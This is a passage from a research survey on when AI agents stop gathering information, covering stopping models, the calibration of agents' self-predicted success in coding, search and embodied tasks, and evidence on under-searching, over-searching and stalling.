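In the first row, a full optimizer partly makes up for the distortion by raising its threshold. The correct reader stops at 93.6% confidence. The doubling watcher waits until it believes it is 97.1% likely to be right, but its actual accuracy at that point is 85.2%. With a threshold of 93.6%, its accuracy would have been only 79.3%, so the higher threshold recovers about two-fifths of the lost accuracy. Because it is oversensitive, the doubling watcher also stops early, after 0.62 units of time on average. It expects to take 0.82, and the correct reader takes 1.17.

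Fernandez and colleagues prove that when the watcher can stop at any time, overrating the signal always lowers accuracy. Underrating it raises accuracy but makes the watcher take longer. With the weight halved and c at 0.1, the watcher is right 97.6% of the time but watches for 1.77 units of time. After subtracting c for each unit, a watcher who weights the signal correctly scores 0.819, one who halves the weight scores 0.799, and one who doubles it scores 0.790.

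In the last row of the table, the overconfident watcher gathers more evidence than the correct reader and guesses better, which contradicts the simple story. This happens because the watcher must fix the duration in advance, so oversensitivity can't operate, and at a high price the cost effect dominates. As overconfidence increases, accuracy rises and then falls, peaking where the watcher overrates the precision by a factor of about 8.3c. When c is below about 0.12, that factor is less than 1, so any overconfidence reduces accuracy. In the last row, doubling the weight adds 2.6 percentage points of accuracy but costs the equivalent of 3.1, so it is a gain only for someone who doesn't pay for the watching, such as an employer who cares only about the guess.

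An AI agent that sets its number of searches before it begins is closer to the fixed-duration case, and one that decides after each result is closer to free stopping. In the model, once a watcher overrates the signal's precision by a factor of about 2.5 or more, fixing the duration in advance gives more accurate guesses than free stopping, whatever the cost of watching. This suggests that a very overconfident agent might do better by setting its number of searches in advance. Under free stopping, overrating the signal always reduces accuracy if the two states are equally likely at the start, but with unequal odds a little overconfidence can improve it.

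#### Stopping early out of pessimism

An agent may also stop too soon without overrating anything it has found. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) studies managers who interview one candidate, see exactly how good the candidate is, and then either hire or wait for a second. The managers commit the gambler's fallacy by expecting a strong candidate to follow a weak one, although the two are independent. They learn about the labour pool from the experience of earlier managers, who saw a second candidate only when the first was too weak to hire.

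In those records, the second candidates are average, but the managers expected them to be better. They blame a poor pool for the disappointment and become less choosy. Because they now reject only very weak first candidates, the next managers expect an even stronger rebound and are even more disappointed.

In the long run, managers always stop too early, and a numerical example shows by how much. In the example, candidates' quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both periods, rejected candidates are lost for good, and managers expect half of any shortfall to reverse. The right policy is to hire a first candidate who is above 0. Managers who study the records produced by that policy conclude that the second pool averages −0.40, and they accept any first candidate above −0.27. Over later generations, the believed average settles at −0.51 and the hiring threshold at −0.34.

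Before that point, the same fallacy can produce the opposite error. Suppose first candidates average 1, second candidates average 0, and a manager knows both figures. A first candidate at 0.2 is worth hiring, since the second will average 0. But the manager sees a candidate well below the first-candidate average, expects the second to be better than usual to make up for it, and waits. With the same strength of bias, the manager would reject any first candidate below 0.33.

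The mistake in both cases concerns the next observation. The manager knows the value of the candidate in hand exactly, so better calibration about the current option would change nothing. Lowering the cost of further interviews would help because managers would search longer, and the longer searches would also leave their successors with less misleading records. An agent that learns from its own past runs faces similar gaps in its data, because a run that ended at the first good-looking result has no record of what another search would have found. In He's model, the bias is harmful only because of those gaps. Managers who could see every candidate, including those their predecessors never met, would learn the true average despite the fallacy.

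## How well agents predict their own success

The calculations so far took the agent's probability of being right as given. In practice, someone has to get that probability from a language model and compare it with the agent's actual success rate.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to get an agent's estimate of its own success is to ask in the prompt for a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer or action. This adds one line of output and works with any model. Lin and colleagues list several faults of such numbers. Models favour high, round figures, training on human preferences may push the figures higher, and the answer can shift towards what the user seems to want. A model also produces the number in the same way as any other text, so the number may match success rates on average without reflecting the internal process that led to a particular answer.

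A second source is the model's token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An analyst can average the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, or show the model its own answer and read the probability it assigns to the word "True". The averages mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts, because the model splits probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" even though they are the same answer.

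An analyst can avoid this problem by running the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree in meaning. This takes a lot of compute for agents, since ten samples at each of fifty steps means 500 generations, and rerunning a step that sends an email or deletes a file changes the situation the analyst wanted to measure. It is also hard to tell whether two actions agree, because different database queries can return the same result and a query's result can change over time.

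The last method uses a probe, a small classifier trained on past runs to predict success from the model's internal activations. It adds almost no computation to a run but requires access to the model's internals. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested two probes on Bash, SQL and Python tasks. One uses changes in the activations over a run, and the other uses the activations when the agent chooses an action. Across three model families, both predicted success better than measures based on the generated text and its token probabilities.

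A model's stated confidence can leave out information that other signals carry. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) recorded runs of Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, in two text-based games and a simulated web shop. The model's stated confidence was close to guessing at predicting whether a run would succeed, with AUROCs of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46. The spread of its token probabilities predicted success better in all three environments.

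### Why a whole task is harder to predict than one answer

An agent that rates an answer to a factual question can examine the answer, but an agent that predicts whether it will fix a bug must also anticipate steps it has not taken, results its tools have not returned, and its own ability to recover from mistakes. Small errors in estimating the success rate of each step compound over a long task. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that a hundred steps all succeed is 37%. At 98% per step, it is 13%, so an error of one percentage point per step changes the estimate for the whole task by a factor of almost three.

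Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, which makes their success even harder to predict. Lin and colleagues studied this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a planning program can check after each action whether the agent has moved away from its goal. The first mistake came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models gave that action an average confidence of about 85%. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake. Yet only about one in ten went on to succeed, because recovering had used up too much of the 50-step limit.

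Confidence can also appear to predict success without any foresight. Failing runs tend to last longer, so a number that falls with every step will be lower for failures. In Hathidara's recordings, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, far above those for the model's stated confidence. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld comparison, the step number alone gave AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.77 for the two models, against 0.53 and 0.29 for their stated forecasts. The 0.29 is worse than guessing, because runs that Llama rated more highly were more likely to fail. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions in runs of about three steps, the step number carried almost no information and the stated forecasts ranked runs better.

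### Predictions on a hundred coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected predictions of success before, during and after coding tasks. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models, attempted the tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success.

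Before the work, the estimating agent saw the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed code changes) already applied. It could read and search files but not run code, so it was closer to a reviewer than to the agent doing the work.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction before | Average prediction after | Average prediction after looking for bugs |
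|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average prediction is far above the actual success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

Taken at face value, the predictions agents made after the work were less accurate than a constant forecast that gave every task the model's overall success rate. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the agents' predictions scored 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. The constant forecast would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

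Predictions that are much too high can still discriminate well. The AUROCs, with 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them, were as follows.

| Model | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

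Only one of the seven intervals lies clearly above 0.5. The experiment provides strong evidence of overconfidence, but with 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, it is too small to show whether most of these predictions rank tasks better than chance.

The paper's most surprising result is that agents seemed better at telling which tasks they would succeed at before the work than after it, when they had more information. The difference was in the same direction for all three models but was not statistically significant for any of them. Kaddour and colleagues omit this caveat from the abstract of the conference version. They suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the agent from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it did not know the exact name of a browser setting that the change required. After seeing a tidy patch,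 it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

#### Falling confidence during the work

The agents' predictions of success fell as they worked. Between the 25% and 75% points of a run, GPT's average prediction fell from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67%, and Claude's from 58% to 17%, which is below its actual success rate of 27%. The drop brought GPT's and Gemini's averages closer to their actual success rates, but it was mostly uninformative, because average confidence fell about as much on runs that would succeed as on runs that would fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successful runs, by 46 points against 38. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

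Claude's average predicted chance of success rose from 17% three-quarters of the way through its runs to 61% once it had a finished patch to look at. An operator who escalated every run with a prediction below 50% at the three-quarters point would have escalated at least two-thirds of Claude's runs, with little regard for which were going well. A similar rule applied to finished patches would have flagged far fewer.

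Lin and colleagues seem to find the opposite pattern, in which overconfidence grows during a run. They asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, a Qwen2.5-32B agent's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts on the same questions were 25 points too high early on and 61 points too high late, although the late figure is based on only 13 observations. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts went from 12 points too low to 42 too high, and Llama-3.1-8B's went from 30 points too high to 83.

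Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams group the predictions. Kaddour and colleagues measure at fixed fractions of each run, so long and short runs count equally at every point. Lin and colleagues group by step number, and most runs that reach a late step fail. In the Qwen HotpotQA test, 77% of the runs that finished in three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. An agent whose forecast never changed would therefore look increasingly overconfident. Grouping by step number suits the stopping problem better, because an agent in the middle of a task can count the steps it has taken but can't compute what fraction of the run remains.

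#### Asking for bugs instead of correctness

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the agent, after the work, to look for bugs and then estimate the probability of success, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. In one task, the patch was a one-line addition that looked consistent with the surrounding code but failed. The standard reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that a later function would drop the new field from the output.

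Across all tasks, this instruction lowered the average prediction by 12 to 15 points and reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

When agents fail most of the time, subtracting the same amount from every prediction improves calibration but not discrimination, so a lower average doesn't necessarily show better judgement. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far predictions dropped on successful and failed patches. GPT's fell by almost the same amount, 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so the instruction did little to help it tell them apart. Rescaling GPT's original predictions with a formula fitted to the outcomes calibrated them far better, with an ECE of 0.01.

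For the other two models, the drop was larger on failures than on successes (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). This is consistent with better discrimination, and their AUROCs also rose. But neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09), so a real improvement is plausible but unproven.

### What newer models do

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked agents to predict their success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. They ran each task 32 times per model, which measures the true chance of success much better than a single attempt does. All three models were overconfident on both benchmarks. GLM-5.2, a large model with openly available weights, overestimated its chance of success by 13 and 15 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

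GLM, the stronger model, is better calibrated here mainly because it succeeds more often. On the easier benchmark, the figures imply average predictions of about 86% for GLM and 80% for Qwen, a difference of 6 points, while their success rates of 73% and 42% differ by 31 points. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of the newest models with published results, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in a simulated home. Each model attempted 100 tasks, ranging from simple gestures to chores with several linked goals. Before, during and after each task, it reported which requirements were met or would be met, and how confident it was in that report. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the agent drop what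 it was holding.

All eight models were still generally overconfident. Late in a run, they overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one run, the simulator made the agent drop a piece of bread, and the agent inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread. It reported progress with 88% confidence while the bread lay in view on the floor. When a model wrongly reported progress and kept predicting the same outcome, its confidence in that prediction rose on average.

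Discrimination was much better than in the coding experiment, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87 before the task and 0.69 to 0.86 after it. However, the two studies score different things, so this does not show that newer models have overcome the weakness Kaddour and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues measure whether confidence separates accurate reports from inaccurate ones, so an agent that correctly predicts its own failure counts as right. Their tasks also vary widely in difficulty, which probably makes ranking easier.

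### How tools and reasoning change confidence

How gathering information affects the accuracy of an agent's confidence seems to depend on the kind of information. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a model answering from memory with the same model using a tool, first with instructions alone and then after training. They measured each version's average confidence in its answers to the questions that all three got wrong.

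| Questions | Tool | From memory | Told to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, and running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the tools' feedback, since a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, whereas a program can crash or produce a result that contradicts the reasoning. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment cannot isolate it because it tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics. The model was Qwen2.5-3B, which is small and out of date. Even in the version trained to use code, confidence in wrong answers was nearly 90%.

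Telling agents more about the task can also improve their calibration. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents run specialist scientific software, giving them anything from the task alone to a full recipe. More information improved both calibration and results.

The evidence on longer reasoning is thinner and comes from single questions rather than agent tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, while newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that long reasoning causes overconfidence, but their results do not support this. For Llama-3.1-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning.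 They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points throughout, which is impossible with an ECE of 0.015 because ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

### Cases of too much doubt

Agents are sometimes underconfident. Claude's predictions late in its coding runs were too low, as were the early forecasts of both Qwen agents in Lin and colleagues' tests. Lin and colleagues also found that in ALFWorld, Qwen and Llama were underconfident about their individual actions while becoming overconfident about the whole task. Lowering every estimate an agent gives would therefore make some of them less accurate.

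FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a different kind of underconfidence, in forecasts by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, a model since superseded. One question asked whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million votes cast in the primary by 1.22, the historical ratio of general-election to primary turnout, and got 1.34 million. It then dismissed the ratio as unstable and put the probability at 25%. More than two million people voted. In another case, the agent correctly described how the UN Security Council might pass a ceasefire resolution but gave it only an 8% chance. The Council passed a resolution in the way the agent had described.

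These cases come from an audit of the agent's worst forecasts, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, events rated at 8% happen about one time in twelve. The label "underconfident" is ambiguous here, because an agent that gives an event an 8% chance is 92% confident that it will not happen. The agent lacked confidence in its own analysis. The cases warn that an agent's stated probability may not follow from the reasoning printed above it.

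### Stated and revealed confidence

All the numbers above are stated confidence. Revealed confidence comes from an agent's choices, and a single choice gives only a range. In the database example, acting at once implies confidence of 95.5% or more. Changing the stakes can narrow the range. If an agent acts at once when the penalty for a wrong plan is 100 but tests first when the penalty is 1,000, its revealed confidence is between 95.5% and 99.6%, assuming that it accepts those penalties and judges the test correctly.

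The stated and revealed figures can differ. Suppose an agent says it is 99% sure of plans that are right 80% of the time, but always runs the test before acting. Its stated confidence is 19 points too high, and an agent that acted on that number would skip the test. This agent still makes the best choice every time, so its excess loss is zero.

Such a split is possible because an agent can choose its next action without first estimating its probability of success. When asked for a probability, it produces additional text, but its choice to continue may depend on information which that text leaves out, such as the signals that probes and token probabilities pick up. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the estimates came from a separate agent and did not influence when the coding agent stopped. A prediction of 73% against a success rate of 35% therefore does not show that the coding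 agent should have kept working. It may have already run every useful check and been unable to complete the task.

Stated confidence causes direct harm when a stopping rule relies on it. A system that accepted every patch the standard review rated at 70% or higher would have accepted 72% of the patches that failed.

An agent can judge a task accurately and still choose badly. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates an agent's judgement of whether a task is feasible from its willingness to act on that judgement and to respond appropriately when challenged. The study extends existing command-line and customer-service benchmarks with tasks that are impossible or ambiguous, or whose obstacle appears only during the work. It keeps the original, feasible tasks as controls, because an agent that refused every task would otherwise get a perfect score for caution.

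## Searching for evidence, too little and too much

When an agent answers a question by searching, researchers can read the documents it had found before answering and judge whether they supported an answer. Few other settings allow such a direct comparison between the decision to stop and the evidence behind it.

An agent under-searches when it settles a point without looking up information it needed. It over-searches when it looks up something it already had, in retrieved documents or in its memory from training. A third measure is how often the agent answers at each level of evidence quality. If it answers as readily with poor evidence as with good, something other than the quality of the evidence determines when it stops searching.

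### Answering before the evidence is in

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark built to measure answer rates in this way. Three experts annotated 190 records of search agents at work, and a language model then applied their scheme to 28,493 runs on seven question-answering datasets. After each search, the model checks whether the results are clear (unambiguous and about one subject) and whether they are sufficient. The evidence is good if the results meet both criteria, partial if they meet only one, and poor if they meet neither.

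In SeekBench, the ideal agent answers if and only if the evidence is good. The benchmark's calibration error is the average gap between the agent's actual and ideal answer rates in each evidence state, weighted by how often the agent is in that state. Unlike ECE, it measures the agent's behavior rather than its stated probabilities.

Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with a plain prompt and with worked examples. They also tested four search agents that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful runs.

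| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but never answered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |

Every agent under-searched more often than it over-searched, but the trained agents under-searched less. Search-R1 was the most cautious, and as a result it left many questions unanswered. Its overall score was almost the same as ASearcher's (39.3 and 39.8 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer), so comparing scores alone would not have shown how differently the two agents stop.

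All four trained agents answered more often as the evidence improved. But even with good evidence, Search-R1 answered on only 8.5% of turns, and ASearcher and DeepResearcher on about 20%. Much of this apparent caution probably comes from the scoring, because the judge compares the results with the search query, not with the user's question. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. A first search that names the director counts as good evidence, even though the agent is right to continue. If a second search finds the birthplace and the agent then answers, it has answered on only one of two turns with good evidence. Its calibration error is 0.5, worse than any agent in the table. An agent that answered after the first search would score a perfect zero. The first column probably understates premature answering, because it leaves out agents that answered with good evidence for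 only part of the question.

The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they had no supporting evidence. Agents that answered too early were therefore seldom right from memory, partly because Shao and colleagues had removed questions that agents could answer without searching. For the plain and example-prompted models, runs that found good evidence ended at about the same time as runs that didn't, so the evidence seems to have had little influence on when the models stopped.

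Shao and colleagues also write that trained agents answered too early in 76.5% of runs, which conflicts with their own breakdown, where no trained agent exceeds 46.1%. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written software documentation, repeats the 76.5% figure.

### Deciding that a search was needless

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, judged individual steps instead of whole runs. To test whether a search was needless, they gave the agent its own output up to that search and told it to answer from its own knowledge. If that answer matched the one it gave after searching, they counted the search as needless. To find missing searches, they took steps where the agent had relied on reasoning alone and compared its conclusions with those of a stronger model, GPT-4o. If the two differed, they counted a search as missing.

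Both tests were applied to two agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B, using questions pooled from four datasets in which each question requires several facts. Two of the datasets, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, also give the number of facts each question needs, so that number can be compared with the number of searches as a cruder test.

| Measure | R1-Searcher | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that were needless | 20.2% | 27.7% |
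| Steps without a search that were wrong | 63.0% | 34.0% |
| More searches than facts needed, MuSiQue | 10.6% | 51.2% |
| More searches than facts needed, Bamboogle | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Fewer searches than facts needed, MuSiQue | 21.8% | 8.8% |
| Fewer searches than facts needed, Bamboogle | 0% | 2.4% |

Both agents sometimes searched too much and sometimes too little, but R1-Searcher leaned much further towards searching too little. The figures for missing searches are probably too high, because they include logical errors that no search would have fixed.

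The figures for needless searches depend on hindsight. Suppose an agent remembers an answer that has an 80% chance of being right, and a search would reveal the truth. Searching is worthwhile if a wrong answer would be more than five times as bad as having to search. Four out of five such searches would only confirm the remembered answer and so count as needless. An agent with perfect judgement could therefore have a needless-search rate of 80%, so a rate of 20% or 28% does not prove that an agent is bad at deciding when to stop.

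It is also hard to tell whether extra searches did any harm. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 answered correctly in 31% of runs in which it made as many searches as the question needed, and in 17% of runs in which it made more. But hard questions probably cause both the extra searches and the wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues attribute both searching too little and searching too much to the model's poor awareness of what it knows. As evidence, they sorted runs by the probability of the least likely token in the agent's search queries. Runs with higher probabilities were more accurate in ten of sixteen comparisons and equally accurate in the other six. The link to self-knowledge is weak, however, because a query with one obvious wording gets high token probabilities whether or not the agent needs to search.

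### Stalling, and what "overthinking" measures

An agent stalls when it keeps planning, searching or checking even though another step would no longer improve the result enough to be worth taking. In one SeekBench run, an agent had to name the winner of the first *Celebrity Big Brother*. It retrieved a page stating that Jack Dee had won, wrote that it still needed to clarify which series the question meant, searched again, and then answered "Jack Dee".

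Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, are often the starting point for discussions of stalling in coding agents. They analysed about 4,000 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the environment. They describe three forms:

- In analysis paralysis, the agent writes ever longer plans and carries out little of them.
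- In rogue actions, it issues a chain of dependent commands at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- In premature disengagement, it ends the task because it has predicted the outcome in its reasoning, without checking.

The last two are ways of stopping too soon. An agent that sends five commands in one step has committed to the fifth before seeing the result of the first, and one that quits based on a prediction has skipped the test that could have proved the prediction wrong. Even in analysis paralysis, the agent gathers too little outside evidence, because it is planning when it could be running something. A high overthinking score therefore does not show that an agent gathers too much information.

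Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the fix had worked. Four experts also rated 20 of the runs, and their ratings correlated strongly with Claude's. Across models, each additional point in average score was associated with about 8 percentage points fewer solved tasks for reasoning models and 16 for others. This correlation is little evidence that overthinking causes failure, because weak models may both overthink more and solve fewer tasks. A comparison within one model is more persuasive. OpenAI's o1 at low reasoning effort solved 21.0% of tasks with one attempt each. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each task and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3%. The score therefore helps somewhat in predicting which of two attempts at the same task is better.

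o1 overthought less, in this sense, when it reasoned more. Its average score was 2.77 at low effort and 2.43 at high effort. Cuadron and colleagues call this a 35% difference, but their averages give 14%. Switching to OpenAI's built-in format for tool calls had a larger effect, lowering o1's score from 2.43 to 1.05 and raising its success rate from 29.1% to 47.7%.

### Needless steps in more recent agents

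A more direct way to detect stalling is to interrupt the agent and make it answer. In *JET*, Choi, Han and Lee (2026) did this after every step while agents explored code repositories to answer questions about them. Average answer quality levelled off while many of the agents were still exploring. In one run by Qwen3-8B, the answer forced after the third tool call scored higher than the one it gave after 26 more. Choi and colleagues found the same plateau in runs by the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some questions may still need the later steps even when the average has levelled off, and nobody knows in advance which step will produce the best answer.

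In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and varied the maximum number of searches. One unanswerable question asks for the capital of Georgia without saying whether it means the country or the US state. As the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at around seven searches, while it declined to answer the unanswerable ones steadily less often. Across nine models, allowing search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate of correct refusals from 54.7% to 47.7%. The extra searching made the models more willing to answer when they should have declined, much as search raised confidence in wrong answers in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues. An agent can therefore search too much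 and be overconfident in the same run.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models a Python interpreter for school-level maths problems. They called a problem easy for a model if the model solved it without the tool in at least four of eight attempts.

| Model | Calls per easy problem | Calls per hard problem | Accuracy on easy problems without the tool | Accuracy on easy problems with it |
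|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 | 98.0% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 99.3% | 94.2% |

Gemini called the interpreter about as often on problems it could nearly always solve alone as on problems it usually got wrong. GPT-5.2 rarely called it. Three of the four models did worse on easy problems when they had the tool, but the calls themselves may not be the cause. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), offering six models a related but unnecessary tool cut the share of questions they answered correctly from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials.

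In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted three kinds of repetition: rereading code, rewriting nearly identical scripts, and rerunning the same tests on unchanged code. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at least one kind occurred in 79% of tasks, and together they made up 6.9% of the cost. With the same model in a simpler open-source agent, at least one occurred in 97% of tasks, and together they made up 21.2% of the cost.

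Other measurements need a more cautious reading, because a short search is not in itself a sign of good judgement. *Sophrosyne* (2026) reports that database agents inspected up to 65% more tables than necessary, and that changing the reasoning effort made little difference. But the baseline is the number of tables in the correct query, which an agent cannot know before it has looked. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of long software projects, the better agents consistently spent a larger share of their effort on reading and searching.

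### Does stalling show underconfidence?

One simple explanation is that agents stop searching too soon because they are overconfident and continue too long because they are underconfident. Zeng and colleagues similarly argue that models call tools on easy problems because they underestimate their own knowledge.

Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the underestimate from the tool calls and never asked the models how confident they were. They also measured how much each model's answers varied over 1,024 attempts at the same problem without the tool. The more often a model was right, the more its answers agreed, so by this measure the models were appropriately sure of the easy problems. But they did not make correspondingly fewer tool calls on those problems. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time, yet often made none on problems it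 almost never solved.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that the direction of the error changed with the subject. In arithmetic, Qwen3-4B's main fault was failing to call tools it needed, while on questions about common misconceptions it was calling tools it didn't need. General underconfidence should instead push an agent towards tools in every subject.

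There are at least three rival explanations. One is that the agent ignores the resources a search uses. Zeng and colleagues point out that such an agent will keep searching even if it is perfectly calibrated, because any improvement in its chance of being right, however small, justifies another call. This cannot explain calls that make the answer worse, which are mistakes even when resources don't matter.

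Another explanation is that training taught the agent to search. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a search agent only for correct answers. By step 50, almost every run included a search, and about half of all searches eventually came after the agent already had enough evidence. The agent searched more even though the share of questions it could answer without searching grew from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Zeng and colleagues saw similar growth, from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem for Qwen2.5-7B. Deducting 0.05 from the reward for each call was enough to cut the average across three maths tests from 5.1 calls to 1.7, while accuracy dropped by only about one point. The experiment does not show whether the model's confidence also changed.

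The third explanation is that the agent applies the same routine to every task out of habit. An agent can learn such a habit by imitation. Choi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's long explorations teaches it to explore too much as well. The surrounding software can also create the habit. About half of the rereading that Hu and colleagues found in Claude Code happened because its helper agents return summaries, so the main agent has to reopen the files to see the code. A fixed schedule can be too long and too short at once. In *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026), agents checked research claims in three rounds. In 62.5% of runs they continued after their conclusions had stopped changing, yet 85% of runs ended with more than 30% of the claims unresolved.

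These explanations lead to different predictions about what would make an agent stop sooner.

| Explanation | What should shorten the search | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | Telling the agent how often its current answer is right | More proof that the source is useless |
| Search is free | Charging for each call | Telling the agent how often its current answer is right |
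| Training rewarded searching | Retraining with a charge for each call | A charge that appears only in the prompt |
| Habit | Different examples to copy, or different software | Evidence, charges and success rates |

The last two overlap, since training is one source of habits. Researchers can separate them by comparing the same model before and after a change in its reward or examples.

#### An experiment that separates belief from action

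*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* comes closest to a direct test. Agents had eight actions to answer a question using a small set of documents. In some runs, the search tool failed without warning and returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, and what its chance of success was if it answered now and if it continued.

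The agents recognized the failure, calling 97% to 100% of the results useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered in at most 7% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered in one of 284 cases, although it was right in 114 when the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

No single explanation fits the agents' stated beliefs. Llama-3.1-8B underestimated its chances of being right if it answered immediately, which is ordinary underconfidence. Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the same chances but still kept searching. Qwen3-8B overestimated what further searching would achieve. The agents also did not act on these beliefs. Llama answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

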